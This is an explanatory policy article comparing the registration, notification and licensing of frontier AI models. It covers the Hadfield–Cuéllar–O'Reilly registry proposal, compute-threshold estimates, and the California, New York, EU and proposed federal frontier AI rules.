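# Registration and Notification of Frontier AI Models as Alternatives to Licensing

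## What registration and notification are, and how they differ from licensing

Registration and notification rules require AI developers to tell a government what they are building, but not to get its permission. Under a registration rule, a developer enters itself or its model in an official record. Under a notification rule, it tells a regulator about an event, such as a large training run or the release of a model. Licensing is stricter because the law forbids the activity until the regulator has approved it.

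Licensing and registration both entered the American debate in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency to license advanced AI systems (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*). Two months later, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a confidential register instead and left licensing as a possible later step. The distinction still matters in Washington. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators, and according to the Hoover Institution it expressly states that it should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

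Most such proposals cover only frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Capability is hard to measure, and can't be measured before the model exists, so lawmakers usually go by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a legal duty applies, typically 10^25 or 10^26. It is a rough proxy for danger. Guha and colleagues point out that a developer could train several models below the threshold and combine their outputs, and that some smaller models are powerful too. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defends a threshold at the frontier because it marks where the government stops knowing what exists, which need not be where the risk starts.

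### Four questions

To tell what kind of regime a law creates, it helps to ask what a developer may lawfully do before the regulator acts, what the regulator's silence means, on what grounds it may refuse, and who must prove what if the two disagree. For the pure form of each regime the answers are:

| Regime | Before the regulator acts | Silence means | Grounds for refusal | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
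| Registration | The developer may go ahead once it has made a complete filing | Nothing; the entry stands | An incomplete or false filing, never the merits | The developer shows that the filing is complete; the regulator must prove any other breach |
| Notification | The developer may go ahead, and must report the event by a deadline | Nothing | None | The regulator must prove that a notice was missing, late or false |
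| Notice with a waiting period | The developer must hold off for a fixed time | Yes | Those that the law lists, and only within the fixed time | Usually the regulator must justify its objection |
| Licensing | The activity is unlawful | No | Failure to meet the law's standards, which can be as broad as "the public interest" | Usually the applicant must show that it meets them |

*Business licences and regulation reform* (1996), by the Australian Bureau of Industry Economics, treats both registration and notification as "notification", which it defines as any compulsory supply of information to a specified agency. It defines a licence as a notification plus prior approval and minimum standards. Distinguishing registration from notification is still useful in practice. Registration applies to a developer or a model and lasts, and releasing an unregistered model is itself unlawful. Notification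 applies to an event, and a developer that fails to notify the agency breaches a duty and may be fined, but the release remains lawful.

If officials can take as long as they like to decide whether a filing is complete, or can keep sending it back with new questions, they can in effect veto it. Drafters can prevent this by listing the documents that make a filing complete, or by letting registration take effect on receipt.

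Notice with a waiting period, also called notify-and-wait, gives the regulator a short, fixed time to intervene, called the objection window. During this window, the regulator may object, extend its review or set conditions. The difference from licensing is greatest when the regulator is short of staff, because a model it hasn't reviewed can go ahead under notify-and-wait once the window closes, but under licensing must still wait for approval.

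The OECD describes licensing as a "go or don't go" process. It lets a regulator exclude bad applicants, but the regulator must examine every applicant to do so. Notification does less. It gives an agency a full list of the possible sources of harm, from which, as the Bureau of Industry Economics observed, the agency can choose whom to inspect. The OECD's *Licensing and Permitting* advises governments to reserve licences for activities that they cannot regulate effectively afterwards and whose harm would be significant and irreversible. It also lists the wish to collect information among the reasons why governments use licences too much. If a government only wants information, a register will supply it more cheaply. Whether frontier AI meets the OECD's test for a licence is much harder to decide, and even people who accept all these points disagree about it.

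### "Registration" that is really a licence

A regime's name is not a reliable guide to what kind of regime it is. Company registration is the standard example of a regime that only keeps a record. It stops two companies from taking the same name, and it gives the public the names of the directors and the company's capital. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) adds that the company must name an agent who can receive court papers, so that anyone with a claim knows whom to sue. The registrar can send back an incomplete form but does not judge whether the business is wise or safe.

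American drug law uses "registration" for a system that requires government approval. Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors who handle controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) under section 823 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, headed "Registration requirements". For the most tightly controlled drugs, those in Schedules I and II, the Attorney General registers a manufacturer only if he finds that doing so is "consistent with the public interest" and with treaty obligations. He must weigh the applicant's safeguards against diversion to the illegal market, its convictions, its past experience and any other factor relevant to public health and safety. He must also consider limiting bulk manufacture to a number of establishments that can supply the country under adequate competition, so the presence of enough other manufacturers can count against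 an applicant with a clean record.

The test is less strict for other groups. The Attorney General must register a distributor, or a manufacturer of less tightly controlled drugs, unless he finds that registration would be inconsistent with the public interest. He must also register doctors and pharmacies with state authorisation, but may refuse on the same finding. The rule on *Burden of proof* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a would-be manufacturer of Schedule I or II drugs to prove at a hearing that it meets the requirements for registration. In most other refusals, the DEA must prove that the applicant does not meet them, and it bears the burden of proof in every suspension or revocation. It can revoke a registration for, among other reasons, acts that would make the registration inconsistent with the public interest.

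By all four questions, this is a licence. Nobody may start before the government has decided, silence does not amount to consent, and officials can refuse on the merits. Shifting the burden of proof to the agency makes the licence easier to get but does not reduce the scheme to record-keeping. General US administrative law supports this classification. In the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, "license" includes a registration or any "other form of permission".

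Section 823 also contains lighter regimes, tucked into its provisions on marijuana research. A researcher first needs a registration, which the Attorney General can refuse. What happens when the researcher later amends the study depends on the amendment:

- If the quantity, type, source and storage of the drug stay the same, the researcher need not tell the DEA at all.
- To change the type, source or storage, the researcher must give 30 days' notice and may proceed if the Attorney General does not explicitly object in that time. The only permitted ground is a need for additional security measures. This is notice with a waiting period in its pure form.
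- To change only the quantity, the researcher may proceed on receiving confirmation that the notice arrived. The Attorney General then has ten days from the notice to object, so the work can lawfully begin before his time is up. This is notification with a brief veto attached.

The Bureau of Industry Economics noted that, conversely, some licences are almost indistinguishable from notifications because they involve only a cursory look at the application. The clause on refusal is therefore a better guide to what kind of scheme an AI bill creates than the bill's title.

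### Publication, incident reports and audits

The same bills often impose three other duties, the first of which is publication. Guha and colleagues use "disclosure" only for information that developers must share with the public, whereas registration sends information to a regulator. A law can require either without the other. Hadfield's register would be confidential, like a tax return, because its purpose is to inform the state. She leaves public transparency to separate rules that a legislature could adopt alongside it.

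Developers register a model or give notice of a training run as a matter of routine, but they file an incident report after a model has caused harm or behaved dangerously. Guha and colleagues favour incident reporting modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's system for the side effects of medicines, and they regard light registration as a complement. If one model fails badly, a regulator with a register can look up which others might share the weakness.

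Registration differs from an audit, in which someone other than the developer checks the model. The entries in a register are the developer's own account of its model, and McKernon and colleagues want them to consist mainly of information the developer already holds. A filing may well include safety tests, but these are the developer's own findings, and an official who accepts the filing has not verified them. Penalties for false filings help somewhat, but they do little about tests that the developer ran honestly but badly, or never ran.

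### One model under four regimes

Suppose a developer has finished a frontier model and wants to release it on 1 March. In its own tests, the model gave people without scientific training real help with several steps toward making a dangerous virus, but the developer doubts that the result would hold up outside the laboratory. Suppose also that the law requires the developer to report its tests and no other law forbids the release. The developer sends the regulator a full report on 1 March.

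Under pure registration, the developer may release the model that same day. The regulator can read the result, question the developer, warn the security services and ask the developer to wait, but it cannot order a delay, even when the developer has disclosed a danger. The regulator would have more power if the developer had left the test out, because the filing would then be incomplete and the release unlawful.

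Under notification, the model is released on the same date, and the regulator can use the same informal persuasion. How useful that is depends on the reporting deadline. If the law lets developers report up to two weeks after a release, for example, the regulator may not read about the virus test until 15 March. By then, if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people will have made copies that nobody can recall.

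With a waiting period of 30 days, counted from the day the notice arrives, the earliest lawful release is 31 March. The regulator may object until the end of 30 March, but only if the law's grounds for objection cover this kind of test result. If the drafters had copied the marijuana rule and allowed objections only over security measures, the regulator could demand better protection of the model against theft, but it could not block the release because of the virus test alone. With broader grounds, it could block the release or allow it on condition that the developer first fixes the problem. If the regulator does nothing, the developer may release the model on 31 March, whatever the test showed.

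Under licensing, the developer must wait for approval instead of giving a release date. It may release the model on the day approval arrives, but if the regulator has not answered by 1 September, releasing it then is unlawful. A statutory deadline does not necessarily change this. The marijuana provisions give the Attorney General 60 days to approve a complete application for registration or ask for more information, but approval is not automatic if he is late. By contrast, a change of quantity is deemed approved after ten days without an objection. The regulator can refuse the AI licence because of the virus test, demand more tests or grant approval with conditions. The burden of proof affects who wins a dispute over the test result, but the model stays unreleased during the dispute whichever side bears it.

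These answers change if the legislature adds a power to suspend. Hadfield wants buyers to check that a model is registered, so that suspending a registration would work as an "off-switch" when serious risks come to light. The developer in the example could then release its model on 1 March and lose the right to offer it on 2 March because of the same test result. The Bureau of Industry Economics called this kind of regime "negative licensing". Anyone may start without approval, but the regulator may bar those who fall seriously short of a standard. This is much lighter than licensing for a developer whose model causes no alarm, but for the developer in the example, the difference may be one day on the market.

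## The proposal for a national registry of large AI models

Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly published their proposal in July 2023 in a short commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Hadfield is a lawyer and economist who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president, is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and O'Reilly is a technology publisher.

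The proposal started from the problem that policymakers knew only what AI companies had chosen to tell them. Outsiders could not find out what a company was building or how it tested for safety, and the companies could only guess about each other. Governments also could not find out who was training a model more powerful than those already on sale, or who would get access to it.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a degree in computer science, doubted that a registry would add much. In a panel discussion transcribed in Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), he said that training ChatGPT had taken about 25,000 expensive Nvidia chips and so much power that it could be seen from space, so "we basically know what companies are doing this". Hadfield disagreed, saying that developers had published the training details of GPT-3 but not those of the biggest models since. Lieu was probably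 right that the companies are known. But satellite images of a data centre don't show what data went into a model or which safety tests it failed, so the case for a registry depends mainly on what developers would have to report.

Under the 2023 proposal, developers would register any model above a threshold set slightly beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They would describe its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, which in the United States could sit in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The model and the data files would stay with the developer, and officials would keep the descriptions confidential to protect trade secrets. The European Union's draft AI Act, by contrast, would have put details of such models in a public database and imposed further duties on their developers. Under the proposal, deploying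 an unregistered model or using its services would be unlawful, and a developer that filed an inadequate or deceptive description would at least lose its registration. Existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might, according to the proposal, let the US government make a start without new legislation.

The proposal's supporters argued that a register would help officials enforce existing laws, such as export controls and restrictions on biological weapons, and lead the government to build up a staff who understood the technology. They also expected registration to separate the "good guys" from people who avoid even a simple filing and so deserve closer attention from the police. It would do less of this than they hoped, because the register would list only the developers who complied, and somebody would still have to find the unregistered models. Customers who ask for proof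 of registration might expose a few, but they would not come across a model that a group trained for its own secret use.

The proposal called registration "an important foundational step" toward licensing where policymakers saw a need for it, such as for models that manage the power grid. It left open whether disclosure and audits might be enough. Two months later, on the panel at Brookings, Hadfield was less tentative, saying, "I think we are going to need licensing requirements." She described the registry as the starting point for an agency that would work out what those requirements should be.

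### The 2024 design

The commentary left most practical questions open. In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues addressed them in a report of about sixty pages. Hadfield was a co-author, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly were collaborators.

Under the proposal, the registry would have four purposes. The most basic is to let officials monitor what the leading models can do and forecast when AI is likely to have large effects on society. In an emergency, governments could share entries across borders, as they do with records of nuclear material. The registry would also help with enforcement, because an agency can't apply a security rule to models it can't identify. It would help legislators write new rules for particular classes of model, such as those with dangerous biological abilities. Lastly, it would build expertise in government. The agency would have to train people to read safety evaluations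 critically, and departments that rarely deal with AI could work from the same descriptions as those that do.

The proposal states that the registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. It also lists measures the registry could make possible, including licensing, limits on access to the most powerful models, audits and compulsory off-switches. These statements are consistent because a legislature would have to pass each measure separately. Even so, a developer could reasonably suspect that it is helping to set up the system for later rules.

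To keep the burden low, the registry should collect only information that serves one of its purposes, and its requirements should match those of other countries, so that one filing might eventually count in several places. It should include no mandatory standards or licensing. McKernon and colleagues don't object to either in principle. They think both work well in mature industries, where regulators understand the risks and the remedies, but that AI safety testing is not yet mature. They argue that a government that imposed standards now would slow down releases to enforce rules whose effects it did not understand. This argument gets weaker as testing improves.

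Developers would have to register a model before its public release, including release through an API (an interface that lets customers' software use a model on the developer's computers). Earlier registration would give officials more time, but developers wouldn't yet know what the model could do, and they would have to report many experimental models that would never be released. McKernon and colleagues admit that a model could do harm before release if its developer lost control of it during testing or someone stole it. They note that drug companies must register a new drug before clinical trials and that nuclear plants are reviewed from the design phase. In the long run, they want governments to learn about AI models just as early, but under their proposed registry a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for a year without filing anything.

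The registry would be national because the government running it needs the power to fine large companies, which cities with their own registers, such as Amsterdam and Helsinki, lack. McKernon and colleagues also say civil servants should run it. They warn against outsourcing the work, citing credit ratings, which contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft. Doing the work in-house also keeps the people who monitor AI close to those who write the rules.

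Only approved officials would see the filings. Besides trade secrets, these might contain the locations of data centres, which a saboteur could use, and test results that would help someone misuse a model. The authors openly acknowledge that secrecy also has political advantages, since a private registry faces less public scrutiny and less resistance from the companies. But less scrutiny is also a drawback. In 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly called it undemocratic for companies alone to know what their models could do. A secret registry would extend that knowledge to officials, but the public still couldn't see the filings or judge whether anyone had read them properly.

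### How the ban on unregistered models would work

The main penalty in the 2024 design falls on the developer's customers, such as a software company that wants to build a product on a new frontier model.

1. Before release, the developer files its entry. The registry gives the model a unique identifier and the developer a digital certificate, along with a symbol that it can show to the public.
2. The software company looks the model up in a public portal, which reveals whether the developer has registered it and nothing else.
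3. If the law requires registration and the model isn't there, the company may not use it. If it does so anyway, it faces a fine that depends on the scale of use and, for large organisations, on annual turnover.
4. The developer loses the sale. It also faces a fine of its own, either a percentage of its annual turnover or a fixed sum for every day that it fails to comply, with heavier fines for serious or repeated violations.

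McKernon and colleagues compare this to the duties of banks to check their customers' identities and of American employers to check that a worker may legally work. The government wouldn't need a large inspectorate, since every business customer would do some of the checking. They don't expect anyone to prosecute ordinary people for using a chatbot, and they suggest giving customers six to twelve months to prepare.

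The proposal bases the developer's fine on turnover because a sum that would ruin an academic team would be trivial for a large AI company. It doesn't set a percentage, but one precedent it cites is the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4% of global turnover.

The third step is difficult for customers because they need only check models powerful enough to qualify, but the figures that decide this are confidential. If a customer finds no entry in the registry, the model may be illegal or too small to need registering. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to solve this by guaranteeing in their contracts that a model is either registered or exempt. That should work for a phone maker with a legal department, but a small firm would probably have to take the developer's word. The registry could issue certificates of exemption, but developers would then be filing paperwork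 for the models that the proposal is meant to spare from it.

### Whether the ban makes registration a permission

A ban on using unregistered models is not licensing, despite the resemblance, as long as the agency must accept every complete filing. The ban is then only a penalty for not filing.

But the ban makes registry delays a bigger problem for developers, because they can't sell a model until customers can find it in the portal. If the law relied on fines alone, a developer that had filed could release its model without waiting for the registry. In their recommendations on customer checks, McKernon and colleagues call for a light and efficient process but set no deadline. The portal could avoid the problem by issuing the identifier as soon as a filing arrives.

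The same checks would also work for a licence. McKernon and colleagues themselves cite pharmacies, which must verify that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. If a legislature later made it harder to get onto the register, customers would still make the same search in the same portal. The 2024 report proposes one such change, which is to require developers to carry out safety evaluations before registering, once reliable evaluations exist. That would still be registration if a developer could report a bad result and release the model anyway, but it would be licensing if the law set a pass mark.

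The power to remove models from the register matters more than the ban, and the grounds for using it have widened since 2023. In the original proposal, a developer could lose its registration for an inadequate or deceptive filing. This penalizes a breach of the registration rule and gives the agency no say over the model itself. At Brookings, Hadfield suggested that a developer might also lose its registration for making a model available to a particular kind of user or a particular state. The "off-switch" she proposed in February 2026 depends on risk and doesn't require a breach by the developer. In her example, one developer discloses a dangerous capability that others have not yet tested for. A company whose own filing was complete and honest could therefore lose its market because of a competitor's discovery.

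The 2024 report recommends fines as penalties. It defines a licensing scheme as one that takes effect before a product reaches the market and includes a way to remove the product if it falls short. Hadfield's suspension power would add a way to remove models but would not require approval before release, an arrangement the Bureau of Industry Economics called negative licensing.

The effect of suspension would depend on how a developer gets back onto the register. If it can file again the next day, suspension does little more than interrupt sales. If the agency can keep the model off until it is satisfied, that developer is under a licence, however lightly others are regulated. Hadfield leaves open who would decide, what they would have to prove and how long a suspension could last. These details would also affect developers that are never suspended. A company about to spend heavily on a launch,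 or a hospital about to rely on a model, would want to know in advance that the agency had no objection. The easiest way to find out would be to ask, and an agency that regularly answered such questions would have started to give approvals.

The power to suspend a model would also be difficult to use. Hadfield suggests that software might check a model's registration status at every API call, so a suspension could take effect almost immediately. It would then cut off every business that had built on the model, including those using it harmlessly, so officials might hesitate to order one. If the developer has let people download the model's weights, the copies would keep running, and the government would have to rely on businesses to stop using them. Hadfield asks whether businesses that run such a model internally should have to check its status. She treats the question as less pressing because,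 in her view, open-weight models are considerably smaller than GPT-4. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 report she co-wrote, which lists Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, as the model trained on the most data at the time.

### What else changed by 2026

Hadfield now bases the case for a registry on "legibility", the political scientist James Scott's term for a state's ability to identify the people and property it governs. States imposed surnames and mapped land before they could tax people effectively, and she thinks they need a similar record of frontier models before they can regulate them. On this view, a government doesn't have to decide first whether Geoffrey Hinton is right that AI threatens humanity's existence or Yann LeCun is right that such fears are ridiculous, because registration would give it the evidence to find out. That seems too optimistic, since much of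 the dispute concerns models that don't exist yet.

In 2023 the duty to check registration applied to individuals, companies and governments, but it now applies only to commercial buyers. Hadfield also gives more weight to foreign developers, who would have to register to sell to the country's businesses even if its courts could not easily reach them.

In the same paper, Hadfield also promotes a changed role for licensing, an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would license private regulators, which would compete for AI companies as clients and set the technical rules that those clients must follow. Developers would not need a licence from the state, but they would face penalties if they had no licensed regulator or were not in good standing with one. This scheme is separate from the registry, which would still require no particular test or standard.

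Hadfield also proposes a register for AI agents, systems that can take a general instruction, make a plan and carry it out by sending emails, signing contracts or running code. This register would have to be public so that, for example, a supplier could find out whom to sue if an agent ordered goods and didn't pay. The government could revoke an agent's registration if the agent broke the law or if its training did not meet legal requirements. Her proposed model registry would not include standards of this kind.

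### Conceded risks and published criticism

McKernon and colleagues concede three main risks. First, a leak could expose trade secrets or help someone build a dangerous model, and information about competitors could encourage companies to race. Second, heavy reporting could slow developers down, discourage them from complying and overwhelm an agency with a small budget. Third, without penalties, the entries might be inaccurate, because developers save time and may avoid further regulation by not reporting. Their remedies partly conflict, because short filings protect secrets and save work but give officials less information to check claims against.

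The sharpest criticism comes from *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), which Cuéllar, one of the proposal's authors, co-wrote. The paper examines registration in general rather than the 2024 design. Cuéllar and his co-authors question whether thresholds track risk, and argue that a registry would struggle with the volume of filings, evasion and coordination between agencies. They use the example of chemical weapons to show why size can mislead. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a specialised model that was not a large language model ran on an in-house server and took less than six hours to generate 40,000 molecules predicted to be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. McKernon and colleagues partly meet this objection with a lower threshold for models trained in high-risk fields, though a small enough model would still fall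 below it.

In an earlier brief, published by Stanford HAI (2023), the critics warned that licensing could burden developers with fewer resources, impede useful safety research and strengthen the largest companies. They added that many of these concerns also apply to registration. How far they apply depends on the registry's design. A threshold at the frontier spares most small developers, since few of them can afford to train a frontier model. The threat to research is more serious. Guha and colleagues warn that registration could undermine independent evaluation. Under the proposal's 2023 wording, for example, an outside researcher who bought access to an unregistered model to test it would have broken the law. Hadfield later limited the ban to commercial buyers, which would protect many academics, but a company whose business is testing models might still need an exemption.

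## Which models and training runs must be reported

Every reporting duty needs a trigger, a fact about a model or its developer that makes the duty apply. The trigger may be the compute used in training, the results of capability tests, the developer's revenue or spending, or a combination of these.

California's 2025 statute sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Frontier developers with annual gross revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have extra duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds.

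The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that under European Union law, a model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer can dispute the presumption when it notifies the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

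Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act would drop the compute threshold. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the bill defines a frontier model by what it can do and covers systems that combine several models. That would help address a problem raised by Guha and colleagues, that developers could combine small models to stay under a threshold. But a capability trigger comes too late to require notice before training. It may also discourage testing. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one brings them under regulation. The EU partly avoids this by basing the first notice on a compute calculation and leaving arguments about capability until afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends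 using compute in much the same way, as a filter for closer scrutiny rather than a measure of risk.

### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission favours compute because this measure combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capability.

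A model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would use 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations of training compute. This is above the EU's threshold and below those of California and New York. The formula counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had a trillion parameters in total, using that figure would give 1.8 × 10^26 operations, five times too many, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the model had crossed the California and New York thresholds.

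Suppose the developer then improves the model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour what worked. If this takes another 7 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that California's threshold includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original run. New York's does too, so the model is now above the threshold in both states.

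The formula is much less reliable for this second stage. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six more, so the total depends on how many attempts the developer generates and how many it discards. It also depends on whether the law counts generation. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the 7 × 10^25 operations. Leaving it out would reduce the reported total to 8.85 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. New York's text counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes generating the attempts but does not explicitly mention it.

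Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions that lawmakers must settle if they use a compute threshold. Developers often train a model on text written by another model, and the law must decide whether the compute used to produce that text counts. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, so some of the work happens twice. If models start to learn continuously while people use them, training may never end. A covered model might help discover a more efficient design, which its developer could then use to train a successor below the threshold. Lawmakers can answer these questions, but two states might answer them differently, and the same model would then count as a frontier model in only one of them.

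### The day on which a duty arises

The table gives the example dates in 2027, assuming each stage of training proceeds at a steady rate. The developer plans to sell the model in the EU and New York.

| Date | Event | Total compute | EU | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer reserves computers for the first stage | 0 | It knows it will cross 10^25 and must notify by 18 January | No duty yet |
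| 1 February | The first stage starts and lasts 90 days | 0 | | It becomes a frontier developer if it already intends the second stage |
| 26 February | The total passes 10^25 | 10^25 | If it hadn't foreseen this, it must notify by 12 March | |
| 1 June | Reinforcement learning starts and lasts 50 days | 3.6 × 10^25 | | It becomes a frontier developer if it decided on the second stage only now |
| 16 July | The total passes 10^26 | 10^26 | | It becomes a frontier developer now at the latest |
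| 1 September | The developer releases the model | 1.06 × 10^26 | | Its public report on the model is due |

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission of a planned run once it knows that the model will cross the threshold. It must do so without delay and within two weeks. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission reasons that developers can predict the size of a large run because they allocate computers to it well in advance. If the Commission later rejects a developer's argument that the model poses no systemic risk, the extra obligations apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

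New York's RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), covers a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to, and who "has used, or intends to use" the required compute. A plan alone is therefore not enough, but an unfinished run can make a company a frontier developer. Gaining that status does not trigger a report on the model, and the first one is due only when the developer releases it. A large developer must also send the state summaries of the risks of internal use, which might cover the model sooner.

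Total training compute passes 10^26 operations only in the last tenth of the reinforcement learning. Stopping the run a few days early would keep it below the threshold and leave the model almost as capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to try this and regulators to respond by auditing training records, which would take up both sides' time without making anyone safer.

A similar problem arises when a second company does the reinforcement learning on a model that it downloaded. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which here is 1.2 × 10^25. The second company would easily exceed that. In New York, the company itself must have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the definition, but the text is less clear about whether the first company's 3.6 × 10^25 counts towards it.

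### How thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date because cheaper computing pushes more and more ordinary models over it, while better training methods let developers build dangerous models without reaching it.

The second problem is that new training methods can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Epoch AI attributed this to the new reinforcement learning methods behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. By its rough estimate, these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the compute in the first stage of training. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so if the estimate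 is right, a developer could use these methods to match an older model trained at the American threshold with little more compute than the European threshold.

The estimate has limits because OpenAI has not published the figures and, as Epoch AI notes, the size of the saving varies with the test. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to apply the new methods at scale. A law that counts reinforcement learning would then cover much of the growth in compute. Even so, GPT-5 showed that a company's newest and best model need not be the one with the most training compute, contrary to what a compute threshold assumes.

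Distillation creates another gap. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability for far less compute. The EU guidelines count the large model's compute as well, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). New York's legislature also covered distilled models at first, but dropped them in March 2026 when it adopted California's wording, the Center for Data Innovation reports. California's wording counts modifications to an earlier model, but a new, smaller model trained on the earlier model's outputs is not obviously a modification. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) identify other similar gaps, including model expansion, in which a developer builds a large model from a smaller one it has already trained.

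Compute used after training matters too. A reasoning model often gives better answers when it has longer to work on a problem, and a developer can run many copies at once. Neither increases the model's training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 operations. They ask whether hundreds of such models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

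The EU and California have different procedures for updating their thresholds. In the EU, the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it, and can designate individual models in the meantime. In California, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

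If the register is meant to track the frontier, as Hadfield proposes, the reporting threshold should rise as the leading models grow. But the threshold should fall as training gets more efficient if the aim is to list every model that could help someone make a weapon, and that list will soon be long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that abilities first seen at the frontier will usually be widely available in less than a year.

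### Covering companies instead of models

Because of these problems, Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office soon after writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, want regulation to cover large developers rather than particular models. Their sample wording would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

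Supporters of a spending threshold argue that companies change more slowly than models do. Legislators with no technical training can understand a company's budget, and a high threshold exempts start-ups. In 2025, the compute for OpenAI's flagship model probably fell, but Epoch AI estimated, from press reports of the company's projections, that its spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A test based on the latest model would probably have missed that growth.

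Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks don't belong to any one model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A capable model with no knowledge of dangerous biology might work with a weaker model that has it. If the duties apply to the company, it can report on all of this at regular intervals, and nobody has to decide whether an update counts as a new model.

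Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections. The first is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that only a handful of firms could plausibly be at the frontier. The second is that small companies may one day be able to build very dangerous models. They accept that their approach would not be enough in that case, and admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

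A common objection to company-based coverage is that it misses well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell. This is a strong objection to revenue tests like those in California and New York, but not to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which depends on spending. A register of models based on their proposal would still need a rule for deciding which of a company's many experimental models deserve an entry, because the proposal identifies only who must report. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a mixed design worth exploring, in which training one large model brings all of a developer's risky activities under regulation.

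### The tests in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill in July 2026 that combines compute and financial thresholds. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning, regardless of revenue or spending. A frontier developer is large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a very large frontier developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

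A laboratory that has no sales but has spent $2 billion of its investors' money on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer in New York, but not a large one. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, put a revenue threshold on the basic category too, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so none of the frontier rules would have applied to the laboratory. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to report serious safety incidents and publish a report on any model it deployed.

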